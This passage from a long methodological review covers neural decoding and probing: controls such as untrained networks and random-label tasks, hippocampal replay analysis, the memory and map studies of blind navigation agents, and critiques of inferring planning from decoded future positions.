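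The exponential factor cancels here because the two cells' combined rate is 12 Hz in both places. When the combined rates differ, the factor lets the decoder use the absence of spikes as evidence. If the combined rate were 12 Hz in A and 4 Hz in B, half a second without spikes would favour B by exp(4), or about 55 to 1.

The independence assumption can make the decoder overconfident. If the researcher recorded each cell twice, the odds in the example would rise from 125:1 to 15,625:1 without any new evidence. Also, if a cell's estimated firing rate at a place is zero, a single stray spike from that cell would rule out the place entirely. The study of waiting mice set a minimum rate of one-millionth of a spike per second to prevent this.

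The prior can also make the neural activity seem more informative than it is. *Interpreting wide-band neural activity using convolutional neural networks* used the animal's past positions as the prior, and in one comparison added a constraint that favoured places near the last decoded position. Both are sensible if the aim is to locate the animal, but they add information that didn't come from the activity being decoded. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* gave every place the same prior probability to assume as little as possible. To see what the neurons contribute, a researcher can also measure how accurate the prior is on its own.

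Unlike spike counts, artificial activations can be fractional or negative and don't vary when the input is repeated, so the Poisson formula rarely suits them. But for two places, the Bayesian decoder is a linear decoder whose weights come from tuning curves. Taking the logarithm of the odds between places A and B turns the product into a weighted sum, in which the weight on each cell's count is log(*f*ᵢ(A)/*f*ᵢ(B)).

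### Was the variable already in the input?

A decoder can accurately predict an agent's distance from a wall even if the network didn't compute that distance. The wall may have been visible, in which case the distance could be decoded even from a network that only copied its input. The natural control is to fit the same decoder to the raw input. For a recurrent network, this should include past inputs as well as the current one, because the network could have stored them with little processing.

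Neuroscientists call the problem "decoding from the retina". The retina contains information about which object a person is looking at, although it doesn't recognise objects. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains the problem with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If each layer of a network depends only on the one before, a sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore recover from the first layer anything it could recover from the last.

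A network computes its state from its input, so the full input it has received always contains at least as much information about an outside variable as the state does. But the network can change the format of that information. Comparing how well a variable can be decoded from the state and from the raw input is therefore informative only if the decoder is limited, so that it succeeds when the variable is in an accessible form and fails when extracting it would take a lot of further computation.

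### Would an untrained network do as well?

A network with random weights can transform its input in ways that make a variable easier to decode. Random recurrent networks also retain traces of recent inputs, so decoding an agent's last few moves from its state is weak evidence that it learned to remember them. The control is to decode the same variable from an untrained network with the same architecture. An untrained agent would visit different places, so it is best to give both networks the observations that the trained agent collected.

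Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained decoders on the activity of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. A linear decoder predicted the part of speech correctly for 96.6% of words from ELMo's second layer and for 96.3% from an untrained recurrent network, so training the network hardly affected accuracy. Training made a clear difference on a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. A comparably simple decoder scored 84.5% on ELMo's second layer and 89.7% on its first, but only 79.9% on the untrained network.

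The untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so comparing it with ELMo can show what the recurrent layers learned about context, but not what the model learned about individual words.

### Did the decoder do the work?

A flexible decoder may learn the task itself. Given a state that identifies the word "table", it could memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the network contains nothing that corresponds to nouns. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "table" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of decoder on these labels. The language model could not have learned the random labels from text, so the decoder had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

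| Network | Decoder | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The 1,000-unit decoder was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Reducing it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Penalising large weights also helped, as did training on fewer sentences for parts of speech. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

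Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, neuroscientists use decoders to trace information from one brain region to the next and measure how much is lost along the way. Machine learning researchers do much the same with layers. Decoders identify parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify, which would let the decoder rely more on memorisation.

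*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Every occurrence of a word needs to have the same label. If each occurrence had its own random label, no decoder could predict the labels in the test set, however much it had memorised, and every decoder would look selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language, in which "love" can be either a noun or a verb, and that pure memorisation is the best way to solve them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity seemed misleading. Its method, which uses prompts to extract information from a language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By that measure it was the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments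 suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the decoder. If that were true, the decoder should learn them equally well from any representation.

A decoder with limited capacity may also miss some of the information about sentence structure. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned their decoders for selectivity, the most accurate one for grammatical dependencies was nonlinear, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the simpler type. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. This measure reflects both the decoder's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it, and Ivanova and colleagues regard it as an alternative to fixing the decoder's capacity in advance.

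### Controls in a 2026 study of language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted these controls to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two fairly small open-weight language models from 2024. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The researchers copied network states from such chains into other runs of the model and recorded which states led to success. They then trained a separate probe for each task and layer to predict from a state whether copying it would lead to success.

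Early states in a chain succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. Two controls tested for this. The first gave every state at a given position the same random label, which a probe could predict only from the position. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any link between a particular state and its outcome.

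They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. These gaps are large, and position cannot explain them. The control probes used the penalty the researchers had chosen for the real ones, which keeps the two comparable but may slightly disadvantage the controls.

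### Correlated variables and unfamiliar inputs

A decoder can pass all these controls and still track a variable other than the intended one. Gessell and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish brain activity for pictures of living and non-living things. A colleague later notices that all the living things in the pictures are small and all the non-living things are large. The colleague relabels the data by size, and the classifier works just as well. An agent's distance from its starting point might similarly be confused with the time since the episode began, because agents often move steadily outwards at first. Data from episodes in which the agent returns to its starting point can separate the two, but Gessell and colleagues point out that some other correlated variable may always remain.

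Classifiers also assign labels to inputs that fit none of them. In another example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs by how friendly they are, and then labels a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog with high confidence. It has low confidence in either label for a rabbit, which is far more like a cat or a dog than a teddy bear is. A decoder trained in one arena may be just as misleading in another.

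### Why a failed decoder doesn't prove absence

A decoder can fail even when the network's activity encodes the variable. Suppose two units each take the value 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the variable is whether the two values match. Ridge regression would give both units a weight of zero because neither is correlated with the variable, even though multiplying their activations would always show whether they match.

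A variable may be present in a network's activity even if researchers fail to decode it. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a study of the regions of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the anterior regions, single-neuron recordings contained strong information about whose face the monkey was seeing, but researchers could not decode it from fMRI, which averages over so many neurons that differences between neighbouring cells disappear. Researchers who study artificial networks avoid this problem, but they may still choose the wrong layer, time step or inputs, or have too little data to fit the decoder that the variable requires.

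A variable's absence from a network's activity can be proven in one case, when two situations with different values of the variable produce exactly the same learned state. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the best possible predictor then has a worst-case error of at least half the difference between the two values. For example, if an agent's network state is identical at 3 and 9 cells from a wall, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 6, which is wrong by 3 both times. This result is hard to apply in practice because activations are rarely exactly identical. Showing that several kinds of decoder fail on the variable but succeed on a comparable one is weaker but more realistic evidence.

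### Information present and information used

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the principle that decoding information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reconstruct the argument for it as follows. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, some procedure must be able to read it out. Brain regions probably read one another's activity through something like weighted sums. A linear decoder also computes a weighted sum, so if it can extract a variable, the next brain region presumably can too, and the variable is in a format the brain can use.

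Their objection is that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from fMRI of the primary visual cortex, even though the measurements are too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that respond to different orientations. There are several competing explanations for why this works. Decoders also identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from a region that specialises in motion.

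The second case also counts against one possible reply, that researchers should trust the dictum only for the regions where decoding works best. Another reply is that decoding is more convincing if it predicts behaviour. In one study, participants judged the shapes of objects, and researchers could decode shape category from two parts of the visual system, but only one part showed better decoding when participants answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of evidence useful but insufficient, because information in one region may be correlated with the information elsewhere that drives behaviour. They would prefer detailed predictions derived from a psychological model. For instance, if a decoder's boundary between two categories matches the one a person uses, the person should respond more slowly when brain activity lies close to that boundary.

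Some of this evidence depends on the coarseness of brain imaging and has little bearing on artificial networks, but the conclusion still holds for them. If a unit tracks distance perfectly but all its outgoing weights are zero, a decoder can still read the distance from it, even though the unit can't affect anything the network does. Trained networks can also carry information irrelevant to their task. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes could decode a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

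*Probing artificial neural networks* partly defends decoding. Decoders can help answer three separate questions: whether information is present, whether later layers could easily use it, and whether they do use it. A linear decoder is a reasonable test of whether information is usable, since every unit in the next layer first computes a weighted sum. But that layer also applies a nonlinear function, so a linear decoder may underestimate what the network can extract. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can remove or change the pattern that a decoder has identified and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

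Even when a network uses the decoded information, its format may differ from the one the decoder's labels suggest. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because the two number systems map systematically onto each other, so it didn't show that the simulated system used decimals.

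Philosophers have tried to specify what more is needed. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information to perform its task. Harding also requires that the pattern can misrepresent the property, which should help explain the system's mistakes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts very similar conditions on information and use but treats the misrepresentation condition as unnecessary. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise stresses the parts of a system that use a representation to guide further processing.

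It is easier to test whether a network uses a decoded variable in artificial networks than in brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) recommends treating an analysis result as a hypothesis about how the network works and designing an experiment that could refute it. For example, if a decoder suggests that an agent steers by its distance from the starting point, researchers can alter the distance encoded in the network's state and check whether the agent turns for home too early or too late.

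## Reconstructing an agent's past path from its memory

A decoder that treats each moment separately may place a rat in opposite corners of its maze within a fraction of a second. To reduce such jumps, neuroscientists add a rule about how far the animal is likely to travel between estimates. With artificial agents, researchers can also try to recover the path so far from a single network state, which is harder.

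### Adding a movement rule

Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, multiplied the output of the Bayesian decoder for spike counts by a second term:

P(*x*ₜ | *n*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁) ∝ P(*x*ₜ | *n*ₜ) · exp(−‖*x*ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ‖² / 2σₜ²)

Here *x*ₜ is the rat's position at time *t*, *n*ₜ is the set of spike counts, and σₜ controls how far the rat is likely to move in one step. σₜ varies between 20 and 60 cm and is larger where the rat usually ran faster.

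Suppose the spikes alone give a 60% probability to a spot 80 cm from the previous estimate and 40% to a spot 10 cm from it. The probability of the nearer spot rises to 99.9% if σₜ is 20 cm, but only to about 62% if σₜ is 60 cm.

The rule reduced the average error from about 19 cm to 7 cm for one rat, and from 5.8 cm to 4.2 cm for another, whose decoded path already had few jumps. The system that tracked the rats' heads was accurate only to about 5 cm.

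Most of the jumps occurred when the rat had stopped running. The recorded cells fire less at those times, so the decoder has less data to work with. But Zhang and colleagues suspected that some jumps reflected real activity in the hippocampus while the rat looked around or planned its next move. A strict movement rule would smooth out those jumps too.

Later methods carry forward the whole probability distribution over positions instead of a single best estimate:

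*p*ₜ(*x*) ∝ P(*n*ₜ | *x*) · Σₓ′ P(*x* | *x*′) · *p*ₜ₋₁(*x*′)

This is a hidden Markov model in which the hidden state is the animal's position. A filter uses only the spikes up to time *t*, while a smoother also uses later ones.

Some methods rely mainly on the fact that an animal moves continuously. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced points across an environment, so a group of them with the same spacing has the same activity in many places. Their activity gives the animal's position within a repeating tile, but not which tile it is in. *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces* (Yao and Yoon, 2025) describes the position within the tile by two angles. When an angle jumps from nearly 360° to nearly 0°, the algorithm assumes that the animal has crossed into the next tile rather than raced back across the current one. It counts these crossings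 to reconstruct the path, without position data or training. The path may be shifted, rotated, stretched or skewed, so Yao and Yoon align it with the true path before scoring it. Small errors also accumulate, so a reconstruction can be accurate over short stretches but distorted overall.

### Replay of routes at rest

Neuroscientists use the same approach on resting animals. When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as on an earlier run, but much faster. This is called replay, and it occurs mainly during sharp-wave ripples, brief episodes of high-frequency electrical activity in the hippocampus. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* reports similar sequences in resting fruit bats.

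The standard way to detect replay is to decode a position for each short interval, fit a straight line to the positions over time, and check whether the line fits better than it does for shuffled data. This misses any event that changes speed or direction. *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* (Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) instead used a model with three movement rules, under which the decoded position could stay still, move somewhere nearby, or jump to any position with equal probability. The model inferred both the position and the current rule every 2 milliseconds, with a 98% chance of keeping the same rule from one step to the next.

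In recordings from ten rats, the model assigned a rule, or a mixture of two, to at least part of 89% of ripples. When the researchers scrambled the relationship between spikes and position in two recording sessions, that share fell to 9%. Only 19% of the classified ripples included the fast, continuous sweeps that the standard method is designed to detect. In the most common type, the decoded position moved slowly, at speeds closer to the rat's own.

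*Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reached a different conclusion. In its model, the decoded position can drift at a steady speed with some random variation, and both the speed and the amount of variation are fit separately for each event. In data from four rats, only about 5% of ripples were stationary, and in the moving ones the decoded position generally moved much faster than the animal. The two studies used different recordings, so the models may not account for all of the disagreement. But replay events typically last only 100 to 250 milliseconds, and Wu and Wei found in simulations that slow movement is hard to distinguish from none in such short events.

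Researchers can't check a path decoded during rest against the true path, because a resting animal isn't following one. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, tested a common detection method on data in which they had scrambled the cells' identities. The method should have accepted 5% of these false events, but it accepted 7.5% of those from rests during the running session and 8.7% of those from rest and sleep afterwards. Even a genuine event need not retrace a route the animal took, because replay can include places it has never visited (*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*).

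### Navigating blind

An artificial agent's true path is recorded, so researchers can check any reconstruction against it. The most detailed study of this kind is *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, by Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023). They trained agents to reach a target in virtual copies of real houses without vision, hearing or touch. At each step, an agent received the target's coordinates, its position and heading relative to its starting point, its previous action and a signal for when it was close to the target. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop.

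The agents used an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its state and what to discard. The state consisted of 3,072 numbers. The researchers trained the agents only with rewards, mainly for getting closer to the target, and gave them no mapping module or training on maps.

The agents reached the target in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never encountered. Their path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged 62.9% across episodes, with failures counted as zero. A simple algorithm that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits had an efficiency of only 46%, even when the researchers told it whether to turn left or right at each wall.

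The agents also spent most of their time near walls, which makes sense because they could find obstacles only by bumping into them. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents instead memorised the shortest routes and failed every episode in a new house.

To test how far back the agents' memory extended, the researchers rebuilt the network state from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the state was built from about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. The agents always received their current position, so they didn't need memory to work out where they were. They presumably needed it to retain what they had learned about the house.

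Cutting off an agent's memory puts it in a situation it was never trained for, which makes this test imprecise. So Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with limited memory from the start. These agents did better than those whose memory was cut off after training, but even with a 256-step memory, the longest the researchers could train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

### Collisions, past positions and floor plans

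The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear decoder detected with 98% accuracy, from the network state, whether the last action had caused a collision. The researchers then retrained the decoder with a penalty that favours using few units and kept the ten units with the largest weights, which still gave 96% accuracy. In a two-dimensional plot of those ten units' activity, collisions formed one cluster, successful forward steps another, and turns two more.

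Random guessing would be right half the time, although always choosing the more common outcome might do better. The result is still good evidence that the network computed something, since detecting a collision requires comparing the agent's current position with its previous one and taking its last action into account. A linear decoder could not easily do this from the raw coordinates, because a blocked step can be in any direction. The result doesn't show that the agent relies on those ten units.

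Wijmans and colleagues trained nonlinear decoders to predict the agent's earlier positions, relative to its current one, from the current network state alone. They trained a separate decoder for each number of steps back, up to 256. Reconstructing a path this way is harder than reconstructing a rat's path from continuous recordings, because every earlier position must come from the same state. In unfamiliar houses, the estimates for 100 steps earlier were off by 1.0 metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a state from a different episode.

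This baseline is rather easy to beat because a state from another episode lacks both the memory of the path and the agent's current position and target, which the network receives at every step. The current position alone helps predict earlier ones. If an agent is 8 metres east of its starting point after 120 steps, it was probably somewhere to the west 100 steps ago. A stricter control would give the decoder the current inputs and the elapsed time but not the network state.

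The decoders recovered past positions less accurately on detours than elsewhere on the path. To identify detours, Wijmans and colleagues marked by hand the parts of 216 paths that formed approximate loops. About 62% of the paths contained at least one loop, and the average loop took 101 steps. The researchers conclude that the agents forget detours because they aren't useful for reaching the target.

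There are other possible explanations. The paper's measure divides the error by the distance between the past and current positions, so it increases when an agent has returned close to where it was. Detours also vary a lot, which could make them harder for a decoder to learn. The first explanation does not apply to one example in the paper, in which a different decoder marked all the places the agent had visited on a plan of the house and was less confident about those on a detour.

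The researchers also trained a decoder to predict floor plans from the agent's final state, marking which areas within 2.5 metres of its path were open floor. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area covered by either. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network. Some plans were correct about places the agent had not visited. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor.

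The corridor must come partly from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory is not enough for such predictions. A decoder might even recover only the path and then draw typical rooms around it. Training another decoder on the true path alone would show how much the agent's memory adds beyond the path.

### Transplanting a memory

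In a 1973 experiment, Emil Menzel had a chimpanzee carried around an enclosure and shown where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of following the same route. Wijmans and colleagues adapted this experiment for their agents. After one agent reached the target, they copied its final network state into a second agent at the original starting point and had it navigate to the same target.

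The second agent had the same architecture and senses as the first, but its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. These figures are not fully comparable because the second agent's average excludes the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, which left no completed journey to transplant. Excluding those episodes from the first agent's average too would raise it to about 66%.

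Two control groups give a better estimate of what the memory contributed. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it received the state of an untrained network that had been led along the first agent's path. Both groups were about 13 points less efficient than agents given a trained memory and succeeded about 4 points less often. The untrained memory was no better than an empty one, so the benefit depended on what the first agent had learned to store.

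The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return journey from the target to the starting point. It also let second agents skip the first agent's detours and cut corners through places the first agent had not visited. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the return journey. These distances are small for an agent that moves 0.25 metres at a time, although some shortcuts may have strayed further than the average.

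In another test, the researchers removed the second agent's position and heading inputs, so it had to rely on the transplanted memory and a record of its own actions. It could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres. The researchers had to add a reward for turning in the right direction, because the agents otherwise struggled to learn to turn around.

### How far the transplant goes beyond decoding

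The transplant shows that a network of the same kind can use the stored information to find a better route, whereas a decoder only produces a prediction. Training the second agent did not affect the first, so the first agent was not trained to make its memory easy for another agent to read.

But the researchers trained the second agent to use the memory, with the same procedure that had taken about 2 billion steps for the first. The second agent is therefore somewhat like a very flexible decoder that produces actions, and it may have learned to extract information that the first agent stored but never used. Its success also does not confirm that the first agent forgot its detours, because an agent trained to take short routes would skip them even if the memory contained them in full.

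The memory-length test is better evidence that the first agent used its distant past, but it doesn't show that the agent used anything like a map. A more direct test would be to change what the state encodes about a wall and see whether the same agent alters its route.

Wijmans told Georgia Tech that training an agent to navigate had produced mapping. The paper uses "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. According to its appendix, the results don't meet neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's stricter definition of a cognitive map, which requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where that is. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how the network stores spatial information.

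### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan analysis on an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, using a different set of houses. They found no convincing evidence that the camera helped the agent build a better map.

| Agent | Measure | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Overlap | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| Depth camera | Overlap | 40.1 | 42.9 |
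| Depth camera | Accuracy, averaged over floor and non-floor | 61.8 | 53.1 |

The untrained network with a camera did slightly better than the trained one on overlap but worse on the other measure. Without the untrained network for comparison, the sighted agent's overlap of 40.1% would have looked like stronger evidence of a map than the blind agent's 32.5%.

A sighted agent can see nearby walls, so it may remember only a rough outline, such as which rooms connect, and rely on vision for the details. The transplant couldn't show whether this is true, because sighted agents already navigate almost perfectly and a second agent would have little room to improve.

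### Later work on memory in navigation agents

Newer studies have found past information in the states of other recurrent agents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the position of their foraging agents 50 to 100 steps into the past. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trained a simulated drone to avoid other aircraft. An agent without memory failed to progress through the training stages, while one with an LSTM reached the last stage, which had ten other aircraft. Linear decoders could recover the drone's position, the distance to the nearest aircraft and some information that was no longer in its observation. They were best at predicting the drone's next action, which is unsurprising because the network chooses the action from the state being decoded.

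Agents can also store information outside their networks. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) studied transformer agents in a task where they had to remember whether they had seen a circle or a key. One agent could attend to only its five most recent inputs, which soon no longer included the object. It learned to wait a different number of steps for each object, so it could later tell from the time which one it had seen. An agent with only three inputs and no information about time or position took a different path for each object, so its recent observations revealed which one it had seen.

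A decoder could probably identify the object from these agents' activity long after they saw it, even though the agents kept the information in their timing or location. To locate the memory, a researcher could move an agent onto the path it normally takes for the other object and see which object it then acts on.

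## Decoding future positions and testing for planning

If an agent plans its route, its network state should contain information about where it is going. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode agents' positions up to 50 to 100 time steps ahead in their survival game, ForageWorld. In a 2026 article, they called this "a strong indicator of planning" and wrote that the agents plan return visits to food patches up to hundreds of steps ahead.

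Decoding an agent's position 100 steps ahead doesn't establish that it plans. The agents were also trained to report their own position, and an agent's present position is a good predictor of its position 100 steps later, whether or not it plans. Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban provide much stronger evidence of planning, because changing the decoded plans changed how the agents acted.

### One decoder for each time offset

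For each time offset Δ, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate ridge regression to the agent's 512 activations:

*ŷ*ₜ₊Δ = *A* *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *h*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *ŷ*ₜ₊Δ is the estimate of the agent's two coordinates at time *t* + Δ, *A* is a 2 × 512 table of weights and *b* is a pair of constants. The estimated position is in the future if Δ is positive and in the past if Δ is negative. The researchers trained each decoder on the first 75% of every episode and tested it on the remaining 25%. They compared its root-mean-square error with the agent's average displacement. When position is measured from the starting point, this baseline is roughly the error of always guessing the starting point.

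*Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, explains the reason for this chronological split. It studies closely related agents that use an LSTM instead of the paper's simpler recurrent network. When Berg first assigned the time steps of a single episode to training and test sets at random, the decoder seemed to decode the agent's position 1,000 steps into the past and future, which is implausible. It was exploiting the similarity between neighbouring time steps, the usual problem with random splits. Training on 30 episodes reduced the problem but did not remove it. With the chronological split, the error at long offsets rose to about the average displacement, as it should.

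With this method, Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded allocentric position (measured from the starting point) better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They could not decode egocentric position (measured from the agent) better than chance. A single decoder worked across arenas with different layouts, probably because all the arenas had the same size and orientation. Decoding improved during training and was moderately better in networks with 90% of their weights pruned. Berg found that 50 of a pruned network's 512 units were enough for nearly full accuracy.

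If the agents had separate circuits for memory and planning, the decoders for the past and the future might rely on different units. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the two sets of units overlapped, but less so at longer offsets, especially in pruned networks. Berg instead reports more overlap in the pruned network than in the dense one. Neither observation is strong evidence for or against separate circuits, because ridge weights are a poor measure of a unit's importance.

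### The agents learned to report their position

The extra training objective compared the network's estimate *p̂*ₜ of the agent's position with the true position *p*ₜ:

*L* = average of ‖*p̂*ₜ − *p*ₜ‖²

Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.025 to balance the agents' performance against how well the network encoded position. The network computed the estimate from the same state that the researchers later decoded, so a decoder that finds the agent's present position in that state is largely recovering information that training put there.

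When the researchers removed the objective, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. Berg likewise found that an agent without the objective did not develop a reliable representation of position.

Reports of how the objective affected behaviour are inconsistent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported that removing it had little effect on how the agents moved but made them perform worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. In a conference abstract, the same group (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents with the objective explored more of the environment in *ForageWorld*, and Berg also found that they ranged further from the starting point.

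If movement patterns did stay much the same, the claim of emergent planning faces a dilemma. If decodable future positions are a sign of planning, then the agents without the extra objective did not plan, and planning cannot explain much about how the agents moved. If those agents did plan, then the decoders missed their plans completely, and decoding future positions is a poor test for planning. The drop in performance in large arenas does not help decide between these, since an agent that has lost track of where it is would struggle there even if it never planned.

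Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not train the agents to plan or to predict the effects of their actions. But the decoders could recover future positions only from networks that had learned to output the agent's present position. The simplest explanation is that the decoders for future positions relied on the representation of the present position.

### Predicting the future of an aimless walker

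An agent that wanders at random shows how well future positions could be decoded without any planning. If it visits all parts of a 96-cell-wide arena equally often, its position along each axis has a variance of (96² − 1)/12, or about 768. At each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells, so it moves along a given axis on half of its steps. Each of those moves adds 1 to the variance of its displacement along that axis, so after 100 steps the variance is 50.

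Someone who knew only the walker's present position could guess that it will be in the same place in 100 steps. If we ignore the walls, this guess would account for 1 − 50/768, or about 93%, of the variance in its future position. The typical error would be about 7 cells per axis, compared with 28 for always guessing the centre.

The figure is lower if the agent keeps to a smaller area:

| Steps ahead | Variance of displacement | Predicted share, whole arena (variance 768) | Predicted share, smaller range (variance 100) |
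|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 95% |
| 50 | 25 | 97% | 75% |
| 100 | 50 | 93% | 50% |

The last column may be closer to the real agents. Berg reports in the thesis that the decoding error levelled off at about 10 cells, near the average displacement, which suggests that the agent spent much of its time fairly close to the centre. Real agents also travel in straighter lines than a random walker, so their present position becomes outdated sooner. However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that expert agents slept for about a quarter of all time steps (a rate of 0.262), and a sleeping agent stays where it is.

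A decoder given only the agent's present position would beat the baseline at short offsets and gradually lose its advantage at longer ones, as the ForageWorld decoders did. The 50 to 100 steps may therefore measure how long an agent takes to get far from where it was, rather than how far ahead it plans. The same objection applies to treating decoded past positions as evidence of memory.

### Position or displacement

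The objection would be much weaker if the decoders had predicted displacement, the difference between the agent's future and present positions. The conference paper is ambiguous about whether they did. In the methods section, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the target as a displacement (Δx, Δy) between the current state and the agent's position at the other time. But in their list of recorded variables, they define Delta X and Y as the agent's position relative to its starting location, and in their results they also refer to position relative to the origin. Berg, using the same notation and a very similar method, says the target is position and analyses displacement from the current location separately. The decoders in the main ForageWorld result therefore almost certainly predicted absolute position, and the objection applies in full.

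Displacement is a better target because an aimless walker's present position barely predicts which way it will go next. It is still imperfect, because an agent near the edge of the arena can only move along the edge or inwards, and an agent that has been walking east will probably continue east for a while.

Berg tried to decode displacement from the pruned agent, which had given the best results for position. At most offsets the error was about as large as the average displacement. The decoder did slightly better for the previous 20 steps or so, so the state seems to contain some memory of recent movement. The chance-level egocentric result in the conference paper probably reflects the same finding, since an agent's present position relative to itself is always zero, which leaves only displacement to decode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the egocentric result to mean that the agents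 preferentially encode position relative to the origin. It also means that the decoders largely failed on the only target that could not be inferred from the present position.

The state may contain information about where the agent is going despite this failure. The network computes its next action from this state, so it must contain something about the next move, but a linear decoder scored on distance may be too insensitive to detect it.

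A better control would first predict future position from the agent's true present position, its last few moves and what it can currently see, then add the network state to the predictors. If adding the state improved predictions in new episodes, the state would contain information about the future that the other predictors lack. Researchers could also replace the agent's actions with random ones while its network continues to run. The network might still track the agent's position, and a decoder might still predict future position better than the baseline, but planning could not explain this success.

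### What counts as planning

Even if the ForageWorld decoders passed these controls, the agents might be following a simple rule, such as heading for the nearest visible food, rather than planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. These plans must also influence what it does. The definition does not require a built-in model of the environment, so a model-free agent could qualify.

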